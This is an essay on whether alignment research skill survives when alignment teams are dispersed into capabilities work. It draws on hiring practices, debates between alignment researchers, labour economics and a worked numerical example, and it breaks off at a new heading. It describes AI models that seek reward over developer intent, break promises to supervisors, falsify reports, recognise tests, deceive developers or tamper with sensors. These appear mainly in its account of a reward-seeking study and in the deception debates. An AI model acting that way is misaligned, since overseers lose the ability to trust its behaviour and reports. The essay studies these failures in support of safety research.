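# Is alignment expertise separable from general machine learning skill?

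## What alignment researchers do, and what the disagreement is about

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. Capabilities research and engineering aim to make AI systems able to do more. Both draw on general machine learning skill, which is the ability to design, run, debug and interpret experiments on learned models. Alignment researchers may also have expertise that a good machine learning engineer lacks. Whether they do has become a practical question because some people in the field now think that much alignment work may be unnecessary.

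Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, argued that AI systems have become better at following their developers' intentions as companies trained them harder, and that attention could move to other problems. A month later Garriga-Alonso quit a job in AI safety, seeing "no point" in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut an estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment research. Some of the evidence for this optimism came from Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, described how some extra training data and prompts almost eliminated one family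 of misbehaviour in Anthropic's models, but added that researchers are still working "on easy mode", since people can still read and understand what the models produce.

If the hopeful reading is widely accepted, funders could move on, and companies could shrink their alignment teams or fold them into capabilities teams. If a more capable model then failed in a way that earlier tests could not catch, it is unclear who could do the work. The evidence has shifted before, though from worrying to hopeful. Early in 2025, deception in new models worried Leike enough to write an internal memo, which Leike says did not age well.

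Such a company or field would have to draw on its latent capacity, meaning what people could do for alignment if someone assigned them to it. Active capacity is what people are doing for alignment now. Closing a team cuts active capacity at once. Garriga-Alonso's resignation, for instance, removed one person from active work but left that person's knowledge intact, at least at first. The disagreement is about what happens to latent capacity in the years after dispersal (the breakup of alignment teams, whose members move to other work).

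Even current alignment researchers are hard to count. In the forum post *PSA*, Nguyen and Barnett (2026) claimed that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI, and listed one small research centre, parts of Google DeepMind and some scattered individuals. A commenter replied that a few hundred people do direct alignment work, counting research on supervising, testing and understanding present-day models, which the post mostly left out. The definition of alignment research above includes that work, so the larger figure is the relevant one here.

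### One project from start to finish

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined whether a model behaves well because its developers want it to or because it expects a good score. The project included most of the kinds of work that alignment researchers do.

It began with a threat model, a specific account of which AI system could cause harm, how, and under what conditions. The system here is a language model trained by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Such a model may learn to aim for what the grader scores highly instead of what the developers intend. This "reward-seeker" acts identically to a well-aligned model while the grader rewards what the developers want. Their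 behaviour diverges when the grader is absent, mistaken, or no longer able to influence the model.

Any machine learning engineer would recognise part of this, because models often get the right output for the wrong reason. Højmark and colleagues cite a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray. But an engineer would need to know a narrower literature to see that a model can also take a shortcut by exploiting the grader, and that a model that can tell when it is being tested may pass every test for the fault and still have it.

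The researchers next chose a causal definition they could measure, in which a model is reward-seeking to the degree that its behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. They didn't count how often a model's written reasoning mentions graders, because a model can act on a belief without stating it. They changed the model's beliefs with synthetic document finetuning, which means further training on invented memos, articles and textbooks that describe a world where some claim is true. Telling the model in its prompt what the grader wants was unreliable, because models sometimes recognised the setup as a test and gave the answer they expected an evaluator to prefer.

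Højmark and colleagues' first version of the measurement failed. To have cases with a known answer, they deliberately trained some models to please a known authority. They then used documents to teach each model what one authority prefers. Behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. The models' reasoning showed that they were attributing one authority's preferences to another. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law favours a certain way of writing lists in code and inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law. Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer. It would have made an aligned model look like a reward-seeker, since a model that learns what the grader likes may reasonably infer that users like it too.

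They repaired the measurement by setting two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader *G* prefers a feature *f*, say double quotation marks in code, while the developer *D* prefers the alternative. A second copy learns the reverse. If *R* is the share of outputs that show *f*, the measure is

Δ = logit *R*(*G* prefers *f*, *D* prefers not-*f*) − logit *R*(*G* prefers not-*f*, *D* prefers *f*)

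where logit *R* = ln(*R* / (1 − *R*)). A positive Δ means that behaviour follows the grader. The logarithm of the odds keeps the measure from flattening out when nearly all outputs, or almost none, already show the feature.

Building the experiment then took a lot of work, most of it engineering. The team wrote 24 descriptions of imaginary worlds, expanded each into about 4,600 documents, and trained 36 versions of each of four checkpoints (saved copies of a model partway through training) from a run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. They tested the resulting models on 14 coding evaluations. One rule for the documents did depend on the purpose of the study. They describe what an authority rewards but never show an AI system complying, because a model trained on such examples might simply imitate them.

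The main result is that a late checkpoint's honesty depended more than an early one's on what it read about the grader. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then turns out to need it to finish the task. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% after reading that it rewards honesty. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. In log-odds, the gap is about 4.2 for the late checkpoint and 0.7 for the early one. A second test, on falsifying reports, gave the same pattern.

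Interpreting these numbers took several kinds of knowledge. The late checkpoint might merely absorb documents better, but in the coding-style experiments the gap grew over training only for pairs of authorities that included the grader, and changed comparatively little for the other pairs. The method also identified the intended authority in most of the specially trained models, although a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. These checks are ordinary good science, and a careful experimentalist from another branch of machine learning could have devised many of them. However, the evidence comes from a single training run.

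Finally, Højmark and colleagues took the 9% to mean that the late checkpoint's honesty may depend on what it expects the grader to reward. They doubt that broader training data would fix this, since a competent reward-seeker scores just as well on the new data, and they want companies to audit for reward-seeking throughout training. An engineer without the threat model could well read the 9% as good news, as evidence that rewarding honesty makes the model honest.

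According to the list of author contributions, Alexander Meinke conceived the research direction and supervised, Axel Højmark ran and coordinated the main experiments, and Jenny Nitishinskaya, who led the project at OpenAI, did most of the training and infrastructure work. So one person can supply the research question while others carry out the work. But at least seven of the eight authors had already worked together on a 2025 study of training models not to scheme, so we can't learn from this project how engineers new to the subject would have managed.

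### Four ingredients and two ways of sorting people

That project drew on four ingredients. Engineering skill is general machine learning skill and the programming it depends on. Problem framing is deciding which safety question to study and what result would count as progress on it; the causal definition of reward-seeking is an example. Threat-model knowledge is knowing the accounts of how AI systems could cause harm, and the evidence for and against them, well enough to use them. Motivation is wanting to do this work when other jobs are available, often for at least as much pay.

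Employers give different weight to engineering skill, knowledge of safety research, and motivation. In its job advertisement *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, Anthropic asks for "significant" engineering experience but only "some familiarity" with technical safety research, and for people who care about the effects of AI. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) put motivation first among the qualities that Google DeepMind's safety team especially wants. They also judge engineers mainly by how productive they are with AI coding agents.

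Alignment researchers spend little of their time framing problems. Leike wrote in January 2026 that decisions based on taste, meaning judgment about which directions and experiments are worth pursuing, took up a very small fraction of the time spent on alignment research. He also wrote that Anthropic's Claude already wrote almost all the research code. But the time spent on these decisions is a poor measure of their value. If Højmark and colleagues had kept their first measurement, the same engineering effort would have produced meaningless numbers.

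The usual way of dividing the jobs comes from a career FAQ by Rohin Shah, who leads the Google DeepMind team. Rogers-Smith (2022) adapted it in *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*. A research lead adds value mainly by choosing and leading good projects, and a research contributor mainly by executing projects quickly. For experimental work, a lead needs strong research taste, strong knowledge of both alignment and machine learning, and moderate programming skill. A contributor needs strong programming skill, usually strong machine learning engineering skill, and moderate research taste and alignment knowledge. Theoretical leads need even better judgment, because experiments seldom reveal their mistakes. According to the guide, the two roles can't be completely separated, because leads must execute to some degree and contributors constantly choose how to proceed. Job titles have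 also become less informative. In 2022 DeepMind distinguished research scientists from research engineers, but Farquhar and Shah now think of everyone they hire as a "member of technical staff".

MATS, a fellowship that pairs new alignment researchers with established mentors for about twelve weeks, sorts people by working style into iterators, connectors and amplifiers. In 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues described these three types after interviewing 31 people in the field. Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from tight feedback loops. Connectors create new research agendas by joining theory to current experiments. Amplifiers know enough to do useful technical work, but contribute most by managing and supporting others.

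The distinction matters because some of these groups are harder to replace than others. According to this account, organisations often hire Amplifiers with little background in AI safety. Iterators from outside the field may need six months or more to learn it, and employers can recognise them from a publication record or a timed coding test. Hiring Connectors from outside is "nearly impossible", because the best way to learn to reason about AI safety is to spend a lot of time doing it, and experts usually need weeks of conversation to tell who is good at it.

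Neither scheme has clear boundaries between its categories. Rogers-Smith names Chris Olah, known for work on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, as a model of the lead who sets a novel agenda, while yams and colleagues list him as an Iterator. They concede that experienced researchers often fit no single label. This matters for replacement, because an Iterator who stays long enough may develop the taste that a newcomer lacks.

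### Three senses of "separable"

When people dispute whether alignment expertise is separable from machine learning skill, they may mean any of three things.

People who disagree about whether alignment expertise is separable may be talking about knowledge. Someone can clearly be excellent at machine learning without knowing the threat models or how to frame a safety question. The open question is how long this knowledge takes to learn, and whether it can be learned from papers or only from people who already have it.

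People who call alignment expertise separable may mean that different people are good at alignment research and at general machine learning. If talent for framing safety problems is rare even among strong engineers, then a few researchers matter a great deal, and others can't replace them just by reading the literature.

Or they may mean that people with the same abilities choose differently. A former alignment researcher on a capabilities team could keep every relevant skill but not want, or not be allowed, to use them on alignment. How much of that skill returns to alignment work then depends on pay, management and conviction. Garriga-Alonso's case is an example of separation only in this sense.

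A person can answer yes to one of these questions and no to another without contradiction. People who hold the survival view expect alignment ability to survive dispersal, while people who hold the loss view expect it to be lost. Much of the argument between them comes from treating the questions as one.

### What each side should expect to find

The survival view predicts that employers can fill alignment posts with capable engineers from other fields, and that tests of engineering skill identify who will do well. The loss view predicts that posts for people who set research directions stay hard to fill even when there are many applicants, and that employers pay more for people with previous safety experience. In interviews in late 2025, MATS found a shortage of senior researchers able to supervise others, which is consistent with the loss view. If contributors are plentiful while leads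 are scarce, the survival view would be right about contributors and the loss view about leads.

If the survival view is right, newcomers to a field will do useful work within months. Ngo takes this view in *AGI safety career advice*, particularly for engineering-heavy roles, arguing that people can pick up many of the conceptual foundations of alignment as they go and that coding skill matters more as a prerequisite for starting in deep learning. On the loss view, researchers who change fields face a lasting penalty that grows with how far they have moved and affects their choice of problems more than their execution. The penalty would also apply to alignment researchers who return after years away, if the field has changed in the meantime.

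Dissolved teams are the closest match to the situation at the start. If the survival view is right, former members keep doing safety work in their new teams, and a company that changes its mind can quickly rebuild the team from its own staff. If the loss view is right, projects stop when the team does, people leave or stop working on safety, and the company has to hire from outside to rebuild. Departures alone do not show which view is right, because a researcher who leaves to do alignment work at another company reduces the first company's capacity but not the field's.

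## The arguments on each side and the assumptions they need

The survival view and the loss view each depend on several premises, any of which could be false even if the others are true. Critics of either view have usually disputed only one of its premises.

### Why alignment ability might survive

The case for the survival view has four premises:

1. Alignment researchers and capabilities researchers do much the same daily work with the same tools.
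2. Safety researchers invented methods that ordinary engineers now use, so much of what alignment teams know has already spread beyond them.
3. "Alignment" and "capabilities" describe AI systems. They don't divide research into two kinds that need two sets of skills.
4. A good machine learning engineer can learn the remaining safety knowledge in months.

If all this is true, a company that closes its alignment team loses little of its ability to do alignment work later, because it can reassign the same people, or equally good engineers, to it. The argument depends mostly on how quickly newcomers can learn what they lack. If they need only months, small differences in the daily work hardly matter, but if they need a decade, shared tools won't help much.

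Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind supported the claim about daily work in a December 2025 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin. He was talking about "prosaic" alignment research, in which researchers look at what goes wrong in current models, forecast what will go wrong over perhaps the next year, and fix it with fairly normal machine learning. He called this "very, very, very similar" to capabilities research. He also said that his team's main difficulty used to be working out what to do, and is now getting it into the product. Google ships one set of model weights, which has to follow instructions, run fast, speak many languages and meet perhaps a hundred other requirements, and a change made for safety can interfere with any of them. An alignment researcher who spent two years on a capabilities team would learn a good deal about those requirements. For this part of the job, dispersal might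 even add to latent capacity.

However, Shah's comparison depends on whether alignment research can progress by fixing the faults of the next few models. He added that the two kinds of research differ particularly widely today, though he expects the differences to shrink. He also said that his team still needs conceptual ability and research taste, for instance to build an evaluation without overfitting to it.

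Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rejects the condition itself. His *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of 43 reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, argues that many alignment problems of superintelligent systems will not appear naturally in weaker, safer ones. The main example is an AI system that behaves well in order to deceive its developers. Paul Christiano, another early alignment researcher, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that researchers can study deceptive behaviour in advance, and that if they solve it they can go on to study whatever it was hiding.

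People who think alignment is fairly easy will also tend to think that it shares its skills with general machine learning. This is a problem for the survival view, because latent capacity matters mainly if alignment turns out to be harder than they think, and prosaic research may not have prepared anybody for a failure that routine tests missed. The failure might instead be a known fault that nobody looked for because the company had closed its alignment team, in which case ordinary engineers could probably deal with it.

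#### Methods that spread

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual example of a safety method that became standard engineering. People compare pairs of outputs from a model, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning trains the first model to produce outputs that the second one rates highly. Christiano helped develop the method. He finished a PhD in learning theory in 2017, then researched alignment at OpenAI and eventually ran its language model alignment team, according to Filan's (2021) interview with him. AI companies adopted RLHF because it made language models into usable assistants, and many engineers who have never worked on safety now know how to run it.

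Knowing how to run RLHF is different from knowing when it will fail. Christiano lists some ways it can fail. Human judges make mistakes, and a capable enough system will learn to reproduce those mistakes instead of the behaviour the judges wanted. A system could also interfere with the sensors or records people rely on, in ways they would not recognise even after long study. An engineer could improve a preference model for years without encountering either problem, since a system that exploits the judges' errors gets good scores.

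The history of RLHF also gives the survival view little support, because safety researchers worked out the method before engineers picked it up. This is good evidence that finished methods spread easily, but after an unexpected failure a company would need methods that nobody has finished yet. The example doesn't show that engineers would have thought of RLHF if safety researchers had not.

#### Whether alignment is a kind of research at all

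Richard Ngo, whose career advice supports the survival view, has also questioned the division between alignment research and capabilities research. He argues that the two terms are useful for describing AI systems, which can be more or less aligned and more or less capable, but work badly as labels for research. Nobody can reliably sort research by its effects, because important results turn out to be useful in unexpected places, as when Darwin's work on barnacles and finches led to principles that cover all living things. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good, since they believe in different threat models. Finally, most machine learning research fits neither label, because it improves performance on narrow tasks and won't generalise very far.

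This seems to support the survival view. If no line separates the two kinds of research, a researcher who joins a capabilities team hasn't crossed one. But Ngo's replacement for that line supports the view less. He would place research on a spectrum according to two traits. One is attention to a model's worst behaviour, which may be very rare, instead of its average behaviour. The other is an effort to understand what goes on inside the model instead of only how it acts. He compares worst-case work to cybersecurity. In an ideal world every software engineer would build secure systems, but in practice security takes different skills and seldom gets done unless it is some team's main priority. If the comparison holds, an organisation that breaks up its alignment team loses something even if every former member remains a good engineer.

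One critic of Ngo's proposal preferred to define alignment research by its goal: a capabilities researcher is trying to work out how to design a better training run, and an alignment researcher is trying to work out whether the result would be aligned. Ngo replied that someone could then read all of Chris Olah's papers on the inner workings of neural networks and still not know whether Olah does alignment research. Ngo also worried that funders would end up rewarding people for professing the right beliefs. He would rather an interpretability team hire someone fascinated by neural networks than someone who cares about safety but finds the networks dull, though another participant in the discussion would make the opposite choice.

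The definitions differ on what happens when alignment researchers disperse to other teams. If alignment research is defined by its goal, a researcher who transfers to a team with a different goal immediately stops doing it, despite keeping all the relevant knowledge. If it is defined by its content, someone who studies how a model represents its objectives is still doing alignment research on any team. I think a count of job titles will therefore overstate active capacity in some cases and understate it in others.

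#### Learning in months

How long the learning takes depends on the role. For Iterators, yams and colleagues estimated six months or more, which fits the survival view reasonably well. Their estimate doesn't cover Connectors, whom organisations can hardly ever hire from outside.

The estimate of months also assumes that newcomers can learn from people who already know the subject, as they do now from the mentors at MATS. An engineer who joins an alignment team can learn quickly from its members. If most teams had broken up, the same engineer would have to learn from papers or from former researchers with other jobs. So even if any one engineer could learn the subject in months today, rebuilding the whole field might take longer.

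#### Aschenbrenner's shortage of strong researchers

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, went further than these premises and argued that the alignment field's problem was a lack of first-rate machine learning researchers. By his count there were about 300 alignment researchers and at least 100,000 people working on machine learning. OpenAI's team for aligning superhuman systems had about seven members in a company of about 400, and they were not its most celebrated researchers. He thought much of the field was doing theory with little connection to real models, and most of the rest was working on techniques that he expected to fail once AI systems exceeded human ability. But he considered alignment a solvable machine learning problem that people could now study with experiments, and he wanted the world's best machine learning researchers to work on it.

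If Aschenbrenner was right, far more people could do alignment work than have ever done it. Dispersing the 300 alignment researchers would then matter much less than whether the other 100,000 machine learning researchers took an interest. He reported that OpenAI would have liked to hire more alignment researchers but that few great ones were focusing on the problem, which suggests that interest was scarcer than ability.

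Aschenbrenner's own favourite example complicates this. It is a project that tried to detect whether a model is being honest without using human judgments of its answers. Its researchers first reasoned about which methods might still work when people can no longer check what a model tells them, then ran experiments on current models. Excellent machine learning researchers could certainly have done the experiments, but the earlier reasoning was problem framing, and Aschenbrenner gives no particular reason to think that machine learning skill equips someone to do it.

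### Why it might be lost

The case for the loss view also has four premises:

1. Success in a field with quick, clear feedback does not show that someone can do good alignment research.
2. Few people can see for themselves where a safety plan will fail, and reading or teaching doesn't reliably produce the ability.
3. Outsiders can't tell good alignment research from bad, so a company that has lost its experts will choose their replacements badly.
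4. Researchers drift towards problems on which they can make visible progress, and they do what their team rewards.

Together, these arguments imply that a company dispersing its alignment team loses people it can't easily replace, gives those who stay reasons to work on something else, and has nobody left to pick successors.

#### Proven geniuses from other fields

Yudkowsky makes the first claim most bluntly. According to *AGI Ruin*, nobody can pay "legible geniuses" from other fields $5 million each and expect great alignment work. He argues that these people proved themselves in fields where results quickly show who is right, and may do less well without that feedback. They also chose fields where others would recognise their talent, even if humanity needed them elsewhere. And since the required ability is rare, any given genius probably lacks it. He concedes that very talented people,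 especially those still in their twenties who are truly interested and have done the reading, have a better chance of contributing than someone picked at random.

The most important reply is Christiano's argument that researchers can learn about alignment from experiments and failures before they build a dangerously capable system. He agrees with Yudkowsky that people must get alignment right on the first attempt with such a system, but thinks Yudkowsky conflates this with being unable to learn beforehand. He argues that researchers already have small-scale models of alignment failures to study, and that there are standards for understanding models that researchers can't yet meet but can work toward. If he is right, a talented experimentalist's habits would help with alignment research. But Christiano also agrees that companies can build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so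 people won't be forced to solve it in time, and that some of the highest-level questions will depend unusually heavily on careful reasoning.

The reward-seeking study by Højmark and colleagues shows how both points can hold in one project. Any good experimentalist could have seen from the study's specially trained models that the first measurement had failed. But someone first had to decide that a method for detecting motives needed testing on cases with a known answer. Such testing is common practice in experimental science and isn't specific to alignment.

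In August 2022 eight members of DeepMind's alignment team gave their opinions on each item in Yudkowsky's list. On hiring geniuses, *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* records a respondent who was "not sure" and asked what anyone had tried. That seems to me the right response, because Yudkowsky gives reasons to expect the hires to fail but cites no case in which somebody made the offer. Christiano also doubts Yudkowsky's authority on the subject, noting that Yudkowsky wrongly predicted physicists would prove mistaken about the Higgs boson. Christiano adds that MIRI would probably fail to make progress on most of the problems that established fields solve routinely, so its difficulties with alignment are weak evidence about how others would do.

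#### Whether anyone can teach it

Yudkowsky reports that he worked out the dangers unprompted and doesn't know how to train others to do the same. He connects this ability with "security mindset", the habit of looking for ways a system could fail. He writes that reading *AGI Ruin* cannot make someone a core alignment researcher, because that takes the ability to write such a document unprompted.

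This is the least popular claim in the argument. Most respondents in the DeepMind survey didn't think researchers must generate all the arguments themselves to make progress, and one thought every existing field of research contradicted the idea. A commenter on Christiano's post made the same point, arguing that people can help mitigate climate change without having discovered it. The DeepMind team disagreed about whether core researchers need to be able to write the list. One respondent mostly agreed, but allowed that reading it could be one of several things that together produce real alignment research. Another claimed to have already written many of the arguments on the list, and didn't find the list particularly useful.

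Christiano thinks that others hadn't written a list like Yudkowsky's because it was mainly rhetoric or teaching material, and they had better things to do. He compares it with a report by the Alignment Research Center, where he worked, on eliciting latent knowledge, which is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when the evidence people see is misleading. He counts at least ten difficulties in the report that are as severe as the roughly twenty technical ones in Yudkowsky's list, and about half of those in the report are missing from the list.

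These replies refute the claim that only people who discovered the dangers on their own can contribute, but they are consistent with the weaker claim that inventing a new threat model is much rarer than understanding an existing one. The people who replied were all experienced in alignment, so their answers show that the ability exists outside MIRI, but not whether it exists among engineers who have never thought about the subject.

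#### Who would recognise good work

Yudkowsky doubts that hired geniuses or their funders could tell good alignment research from bad. He has slightly more hope for promising people large payments after they produce good work, since funders then wouldn't have to predict who will succeed. They would still need somebody to judge the work.

Christiano is more optimistic about judging. He argues that in virtually every area of research and development, checking a result is much easier than producing it. He was discussing whether people could check research proposed by AI systems, but if the claim also holds for alignment, a handful of remaining experts could assess the work of many newcomers. It is less reassuring about choosing people before they have produced anything, since yams and colleagues say that even experts need weeks to recognise a Connector. I find this the most plausible premise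 in the loss argument, but it concerns the last few experts, so a company that keeps five good judges avoids most of the problem, whatever happens to the rest of the team.

#### Drift towards tractable problems

John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), which he calls a postmortem, gives the fullest account of how researchers come to work on the wrong problems. It opens with the joke about the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Wentworth assumes that most alignment researchers are doing the same and tries to explain why.

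The main explanation is selection. Two new researchers, Alice and Bob, join a fellowship. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, comes to understand why it is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to policy work. Bob works on debate, a proposal for having AI systems argue with each other in front of a judge. He soon has some small but tangible results, so he carries on. Funders keep paying him because they can see those results, though nobody can easily measure whether his work helps humanity survive. If this happens across a field, most of its members will be working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter.

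Wentworth adds a psychological mechanism, illustrated by a third researcher, Carol. She notices that an AI system that tampers with its sensors could make its own faults undetectable. She briefly wonders how to manage without trusting the sensors at all, but sees no way to start. She turns back to something easier and justifies this afterwards, for example by saying that an easier version will still make useful progress. She gets enough encouragement from friends who treat her work as useful.

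Companies also select for convenient views. Wentworth imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to build advanced AI but needs a safety strategy. One adviser thinks alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing. The other holds views that might permit racing if interpreted loosely. The executive adopts the second adviser's more convenient views, and an even more convenient version spreads through the company.

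All of these people are imaginary, and Wentworth gives no data on how often such things happen. But Christiano, who is on the other side, accepts part of the diagnosis. He agrees that people gravitate to whatever is most tractable and that relatively few researchers concentrate on the technical problems most relevant to catastrophe. He adds that alignment might suffer more from this than other fields, because scientists elsewhere usually pick problems that are just within reach, whereas people took up alignment because it was important, with no assurance that it could be solved.

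The main objection came from the researcher Leo Gao, whom a later reviewer of Wentworth's post quotes with approval. Gao argued that in many fields most work is poor, often predictably so, but a few people do good work anyway. Gao compared alignment with capabilities research, where the ideas that mattered most in hindsight were unpopular at first. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and an early paper on how performance improves with scale went almost unnoticed. Wentworth replied that the complaint was about the worst work spreading best, not about the amount of bad work. The reviewer who quoted Gao thought that much so-called streetlighting is a sensible focus on problems researchers can solve, but granted that AI companies have incentives to think alignment is easy. Another reviewer found the account of Carol insightful but thought that researchers with well-developed taste can do great work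 by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the hardest problem.

For the question of dispersal, people's tendency to drift towards visible progress matters more than the dispute over how much current work is worthless. If they drift this way even inside alignment teams, they will presumably drift faster in a team where visible progress means a higher benchmark score. Ngo makes a similar prediction when he writes of the pressure in capabilities work to trade worst-case performance for average performance. A former alignment researcher could drift without forgetting anything, just because a manager rewards something else and the researcher, like Bob, moves to work that gets results.

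### Wentworth's physicists

Wentworth's remedy is hard to place on either side. He says that student clubs in the effective altruism movement have supplied most newcomers to the field, and that these are fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates who lack the skill to find a way into the hard problems. (The first reviewer disputes some of the facts here, including the technical background of MATS fellows.) Wentworth would recruit people at about the level of a physics postdoc, with or without the degree. In later discussion, he explained that he was thinking more of the applied mathematics physicists know than of their raw intelligence. In his view, people usually find a way into a hard alignment problem by noticing that it resembles something they know and using the tools that work there. He thinks a motivated person could learn enough by self-study, but he has tried training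 people and found no substitute for years of technical work.

Part of this favours the loss view. Wentworth denies that a doctorate in machine learning gives comparable technical skill, so strong machine learning engineers could not simply take the physicists' place. He also wants the physicists to form a community, mostly separate from the existing field, whose members encourage one another to stay on hard problems, and no capabilities team would offer them that encouragement.

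The rest favours the survival view, or at least makes dispersal look less harmful. Closing an alignment team doesn't destroy the ability that Wentworth values, which is found in physics departments. If most current researchers really are working on easier problems instead of the hard ones, their dispersal removes few people who could have solved the hard ones. Even Yudkowsky is less hostile to outside talent than the item about geniuses suggests. *AGI Ruin* mentions, among the features of a world that survives, that half the people going into string theory went into alignment instead and made real progress.

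Wentworth and Aschenbrenner therefore agree that the field needs stronger people from outside it. They disagree about where to look because Aschenbrenner thinks alignment is a machine learning problem, while Wentworth thinks its core requires broader mathematical tools. Neither puts much value on the knowledge that the present alignment workforce has accumulated, which dispersal would destroy according to the loss view.

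### General, specific and task-specific skill

Economists have studied a similar question for decades: which skills workers can take with them when they change employers. Becker (1962), in *Investment in Human Capital*, defined general training as training that is useful in many firms besides the one that provides it. A machinist trained in the army can work for a steel or aircraft firm, and a doctor who interned at one hospital can practise at others. Kessler and Lülfesmann (2002), in *The Theory of Human Capital Revisited*, summarize the case of specific training, which employers are willing to pay for because workers cannot transfer it to outside firms.

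Becker's theory also predicts who pays for general training. An employer can recover the cost only if the trained worker later produces more than the worker earns. But when other firms value the training just as highly, competition pushes the wage up by the full amount of the extra output, and nothing is left for the employer who did the training. Employers will therefore provide it only if trainees bear the cost, which they do by accepting a lower wage in the meantime:

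*W* = *M* − *C*

Here *W* is the wage during training, *M* is what the trainee could have produced by working normally, and *C* is the total cost of training, including the output lost while the trainee learns.

Knowledge of threat models is general in this sense, because several AI companies and non-profit organisations can use it. Becker's theory therefore predicts that a company will be reluctant to pay for its staff to learn it, and that a capabilities team with no use for it will be even more reluctant. Researchers who moved to such a team would have to keep up with the safety literature in their own time. This prediction is rough, because Becker assumed perfectly competitive labour markets, and a market with a few hundred specialists and a handful of large employers isn't perfectly competitive. Kessler and Lülfesmann also argue that employers have some reason to invest in general training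 when they can provide specific training as well.

Becker's distinction is about changing employers, but dispersal often changes a person's tasks while the employer stays the same. Gathmann and Schönberg's account in *How General is Human Capital?* (2008) fits this case better. They propose that people acquire skill at tasks, and that occupations combine the same tasks in different proportions. A carpenter who becomes a cabinet maker therefore keeps more skill than one who becomes a baker.

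In the simplest version there are two tasks, analytical and manual. Let *a* be the weight of analytical tasks in the old occupation and *b* their weight in the new one, each between 0 and 1. The distance between the occupations is |*a* − *b*|, and a worker who moves can transfer this share of the accumulated skill:

share transferred = 1 − |*a* − *b*|

Someone who moves from an occupation with an analytical weight of 0.75 to one with a weight of 0.5 keeps 75% of their skill. Someone who moves from purely analytical to purely manual work keeps none of it.

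Gathmann and Schönberg measured the distances between occupations using surveys in which 30,000 German employees reported their tasks, and combined them with social security records of more than 100,000 workers' careers from 1975 to 2001. Bakers and cooks were very close. The longest move in the data was from banker to unskilled construction worker. People mostly moved to similar occupations, and made shorter moves as they gained experience. Displaced workers who found similar work lost 12% of their wages, while those who had to move to a very distant occupation lost almost three times as much. In the published version, *How general is human capital?* (2010), they conclude that skills are more portable than economists had thought, and that task-specific skill accounts for up to 52% of wage growth.

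By this measure, alignment and capabilities research would be close to each other. Both jobs consist largely of programming, running experiments and interpreting results, so nearly all of a researcher's skill should transfer in either direction. This makes the survival view's claim about daily work more exact and adds evidence from a whole labour market.

But this evidence could miss the loss of an important skill. If employers cannot recognise good problem framing, its loss may never affect anyone's salary. The distance also depends on how large a part each task plays in the job, and Leike noted that decisions based on taste take up little of an alignment researcher's time. Losing that skill would therefore count for little in the measure, even if everything else depended on it.

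### A worked example

The next question is how a strong skill and a weak one combine in the same person. The numbers here are invented and only illustrate what depends on what.

Suppose a company moves 100 alignment researchers to other teams, and each starts with engineering skill of 1.0 and framing knowledge of 1.0. After some years, their engineering skill is still 1.0, but their framing knowledge has fallen to 0.3. Three formulas give different estimates of what each researcher could now contribute to alignment.

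If the two inputs substitute for each other, so that good engineering makes up for poor framing, capacity is their average, (1.0 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.65. If they partly complement each other, so that each is more useful when the other is high, the geometric mean is a reasonable choice, √(1.0 × 0.3) ≈ 0.55. If the weaker input sets the limit, because running an experiment well can't make up for asking the wrong question, capacity is the minimum, 0.3.

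Now suppose that the company has assigned only 10 of the 100 to alignment.

| How the inputs combine | Capacity per person | Latent capacity of all 100 | Active capacity of the 10 assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.65 | 65 | 6.5 |
| Geometric mean | 0.55 | 55 | 5.5 |
| Minimum | 0.3 | 30 | 3 |

People who hold the survival view would combine the skills using something like the average, and people who hold the loss view would use something like the minimum. This choice changes the result by a factor of a little more than two, while assigning 10 people instead of 100 changes it by a factor of ten. With these numbers, the company's decision about how many people to assign matters more than the dispute over how the skills combine. Framing knowledge would have to fall to about 0.05 for the average and the minimum to differ by a factor of ten.

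The formulas also differ in how much the weight given to framing affects the result. If framing gets a weight of one tenth, to reflect the small share of time it takes, the average rises to 0.93 and the geometric mean to about 0.89, but the minimum stays at 0.3. So someone can answer the first two formulas, but not the third, by pointing out that researchers spend little time on framing.

The example leaves out at least two possibilities. The company could have kept ten researchers on alignment throughout, rather than bringing people back after years away. Their framing knowledge would presumably have stayed at 1.0, and active capacity would be 10 on every formula. The example also treats each researcher as working alone, but a good research lead could make up for weak framing in a whole team. A company that kept its leads and dispersed everyone else would then lose much less than the minimum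 suggests, and one that dispersed only its leads might lose more than the average suggests.

Assignment is also the easier of the two to reverse. An alarmed company could move all 100 people back in a week, which would raise active capacity from between 3 and 6.5 to between 30 and 65. After that, the formula and the time researchers need to relearn what they have forgotten both matter a great deal. Capacity would return to near 100 within months on the survival view, but on the loss view it might stay near 30 until the company found somebody who could tell the researchers what to work on.

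## What employers say they hire for

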